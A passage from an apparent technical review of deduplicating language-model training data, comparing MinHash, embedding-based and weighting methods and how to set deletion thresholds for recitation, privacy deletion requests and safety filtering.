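The result also did not carry over to FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the dataset. Hugging Face, which developed both, reported in an online discussion that removing near copies across snapshots reduced FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion tokens to about 200 billion. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did neither better nor worse. One possible explanation is that the repeated copies in FineWeb had given more weight to good pages, which no longer mattered once the filter for educational text had discarded most of the poor ones.

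### Cutting passages out of documents

Removing single lines or passages instead of whole documents can leave text that makes little sense. Penedo and colleagues tried several such methods on the 20 trillion tokens that remained after deduplication within snapshots. One kept a single, randomly chosen copy of every repeated line, which removed 77.8% of the tokens. Another targeted repeated groups of three lines and removed 80.9%. Models trained on the remaining text scored worse than those trained on the original 20 trillion tokens.

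Choosing at random which copy of each duplicated line to keep can break up a page that appears in many snapshots. Suppose a page of 20 different lines appears in 20 identical copies. If the program chooses independently for each line, the surviving lines are scattered among the copies, with an average of one per copy. MinHash would have kept one complete page. Penedo and colleagues also tried a version that ignored short lines and then dropped documents with fewer than three sentences. If each line is a sentence, about 92% of the copies would fall below that limit, and most of the page would be lost.

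Removing repeated passages also damages the text around them. When a program removes a paragraph, the model learns to continue from the sentence before it to the sentence after it, though the two were never adjacent. An answer may lose its question, or "she" may lose the name it refers to. Repeated lines, such as the standard opening of a computer program or the refrain of a song, are often useful too.

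However, damaged documents cannot fully explain the lower scores. Keeping only one page per web address also made the models worse, even though this method deletes whole documents and leaves the rest intact. Limited cutting does not necessarily do harm, either. The RefinedWeb pipeline removed exact repeated passages as well as near copies, and models trained on the resulting dataset scored as well as those trained on the best deduplicated version of FineWeb.

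The risk of deleting unrelated text increases as the required match gets shorter. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated lingering completions by deleting 50-token stretches that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target. The Marchetti sentence contains "in the spring of 1931", so this rule could also cut a passage from any history of the banking crisis that began in Austria then, if it uses the phrase. A developer can avoid leaving a gap in the document by keeping the passage and excluding its tokens from the loss, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text.

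### The measurements side by side

The table brings together the main measured figures. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Source | Method and setting | Variants caught | Harmless text flagged | Computation | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silcock and colleagues | MinHash, newspapers | Score of 73.7 out of 100 | – | 3 h 40 min for 19 GB, mostly without a GPU | – |
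| Silcock and colleagues | Trained embedding model, newspapers | Score of 91.5 out of 100 | – | 11 h 45 min for 19 GB on one GPU | – |
| Silcock and colleagues | MinHash, patents | 733 patents | 16% of groups only it found | – | – |
| Silcock and colleagues | Trained embedding model, patents | 7,431 patents | 4% of groups only it found | – | – |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Language model as judge, pre-selected pairs | At least 96% of pairs with the same task | Up to 5.5% of other pairs | – | – |
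| Spiesberger and colleagues | Fine-tuned classifiers, pre-selected pairs | 84% to 89% | 0.7% to 0.8% of other pairs | – | – |
| Yoneda and colleagues | Soft search, 1.4 trillion tokens | – | – | Under 0.3 s per query, with a 21.6 TB index | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | SemDeDup, half of the images removed | – | – | About 1% of training cost over 32 passes | Accuracy 0.5 points lower |
| Abbas and colleagues | SemDeDup, 20% of C4 removed | – | – | – | Same as a MinHash-based method that removed 4% |
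| Penedo and colleagues | MinHash within web snapshots | – | – | – | Clear improvement |
| Penedo and colleagues | MinHash across web snapshots | – | – | – | Little improvement |
| Liu and colleagues | Any shared run of five tokens | – | – | – | Lingering completions down from up to 40% to about 1% |

No row is complete. Researchers who measured how many variants a method finds did not train a model on the remaining data, and most of those who trained models did not know how many variants remained. Only Liu and colleagues, in the last row, tested whether a model had lost the removed text. The other figures in that column measure general ability, which could stay the same whether or not the model retained information about Marchetti's workshop.

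The MinHash figures also come from very different settings, so the rows do not form a ranking. But when Silcock and colleagues compared methods on the same text, the trained embedding model found more copies than MinHash and made fewer errors.

### Giving copies less weight

A developer can give near copies less weight instead of deleting them, as *SoftDedup* (2024) proposes doing to speed up pretraining. If a text has 100 copies, for example, the developer could train on each of them a hundredth as often, so that together they have about as much influence as one copy. A harmless document matched by mistake would then have less influence but stay in the training data.

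The FineWeb results give some indirect support for this. Keeping one copy from each snapshot gave long-lived pages more weight than keeping one copy overall, and models trained on the per-snapshot data did better. But Penedo and colleagues did not test weights directly, and the best weight for a page is unlikely to be the number of snapshots it appears in.

*CuraWeb* also uses weighted voting to soften the threshold for pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 1.00, where a fixed cut-off might delete too much. It reports that this keeps a substantial amount of useful technical text at the scale of a billion documents. Its developers had good reason to look for duplicates by meaning, since some of their clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents and were up to 99.96% duplicates.

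Lower weights could help prevent recitation, because models seldom memorize passages that appear only a few times in training. They are much less suitable for deletion requests. A model could still learn Marchetti's address from a page that appears less often in training, and the person who asked for the address to be removed would be unlikely to accept a lower weight as deletion. Saving borderline documents has the same drawback, since some of them may be the paraphrases that a deletion request should cover.

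### Removing whole groups

Even heavy deduplication, such as the removal of about 80% of the manufacturing texts in *ManufactuBERT*, is designed to keep an example from each group of similar texts. A developer who has to remove a text needs to find its group and delete every member.

Grouping documents can also catch variants that a direct comparison would miss. Suppose one website shortens an article and another rewrites the shortened version. The rewrite may be too different from the original to match it, but both match the shortened version. Penedo and colleagues' software puts two documents in the same group if both match a third, so it would group the rewrite with the original.

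The same chains can spread mistakes. If one false match links two groups of six articles, the software merges them, and a request to delete one article removes all twelve. Silcock and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that can separate densely connected groups joined by only a few links. The embedding model's groups were close to the right size on average. The MinHash groups were nearly twice as large, so deleting whole MinHash groups would probably have removed many unrelated articles.

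This is good evidence that software can group edited copies, but Silcock and colleagues did not train a model after deleting whole groups. An obvious next experiment is to repeat Liu and colleagues' retraining, deleting whole groups instead of n-gram matches, and count how many deleted passages the model still reproduces.

### Setting the threshold by purpose

How strict a filter should be depends on which mistake costs more. Let v be the harm from leaving a variant in the data and c the harm from deleting a harmless document. If the software gives a document a probability p of being a variant, deleting it is worthwhile when pv is greater than (1 − p)c, or

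p > c / (c + v)

If leaving in a page about a biological weapon is 100 times as bad as losing a harmless page, the developer should delete any page with more than about a 1% probability of being a duplicate. If the aim is only to save computation, and a leftover duplicate does a tenth as much harm as losing a good page, the threshold rises to about 91%. How bad each mistake is remains a matter of judgment. These thresholds also work only if the software's probabilities are accurate on the actual corpus, and a cosine similarity of 0.9 does not mean a 90% probability that a page is a duplicate.

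Current practice differs in much the same way. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents to keep out text related to biological threats, and their model's general ability hardly changed. A developer could not delete 8% of the corpus for each of a thousand deletion requests. Abbas and colleagues wanted to train more efficiently, so they chose thresholds that would produce a dataset of a given size.

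The purpose should also determine what the software compares. For recitation, shared tokens matter most, so fuzzy matching with a low threshold is a sensible choice. For facts and test questions, the software has to compare meaning. In the newspaper results, training on examples of the right kind of match raised the embedding model's score from 70 to 91.5, which suggests that such training helps more than adjusting a threshold.

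Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing thresholds on embedding similarity with a small, openly released model that decides whether two texts are semantic duplicates. Their own classifiers are a first step, but each was trained on pairs for one benchmark, and a classifier trained to recognize equivalent Python exercises can't be expected to recognize a home address in another language. For deletion requests, developers would need labelled examples of paraphrased and translated personal facts, along with near misses such as the sentence in which Marchetti closes her workshop in 1934.
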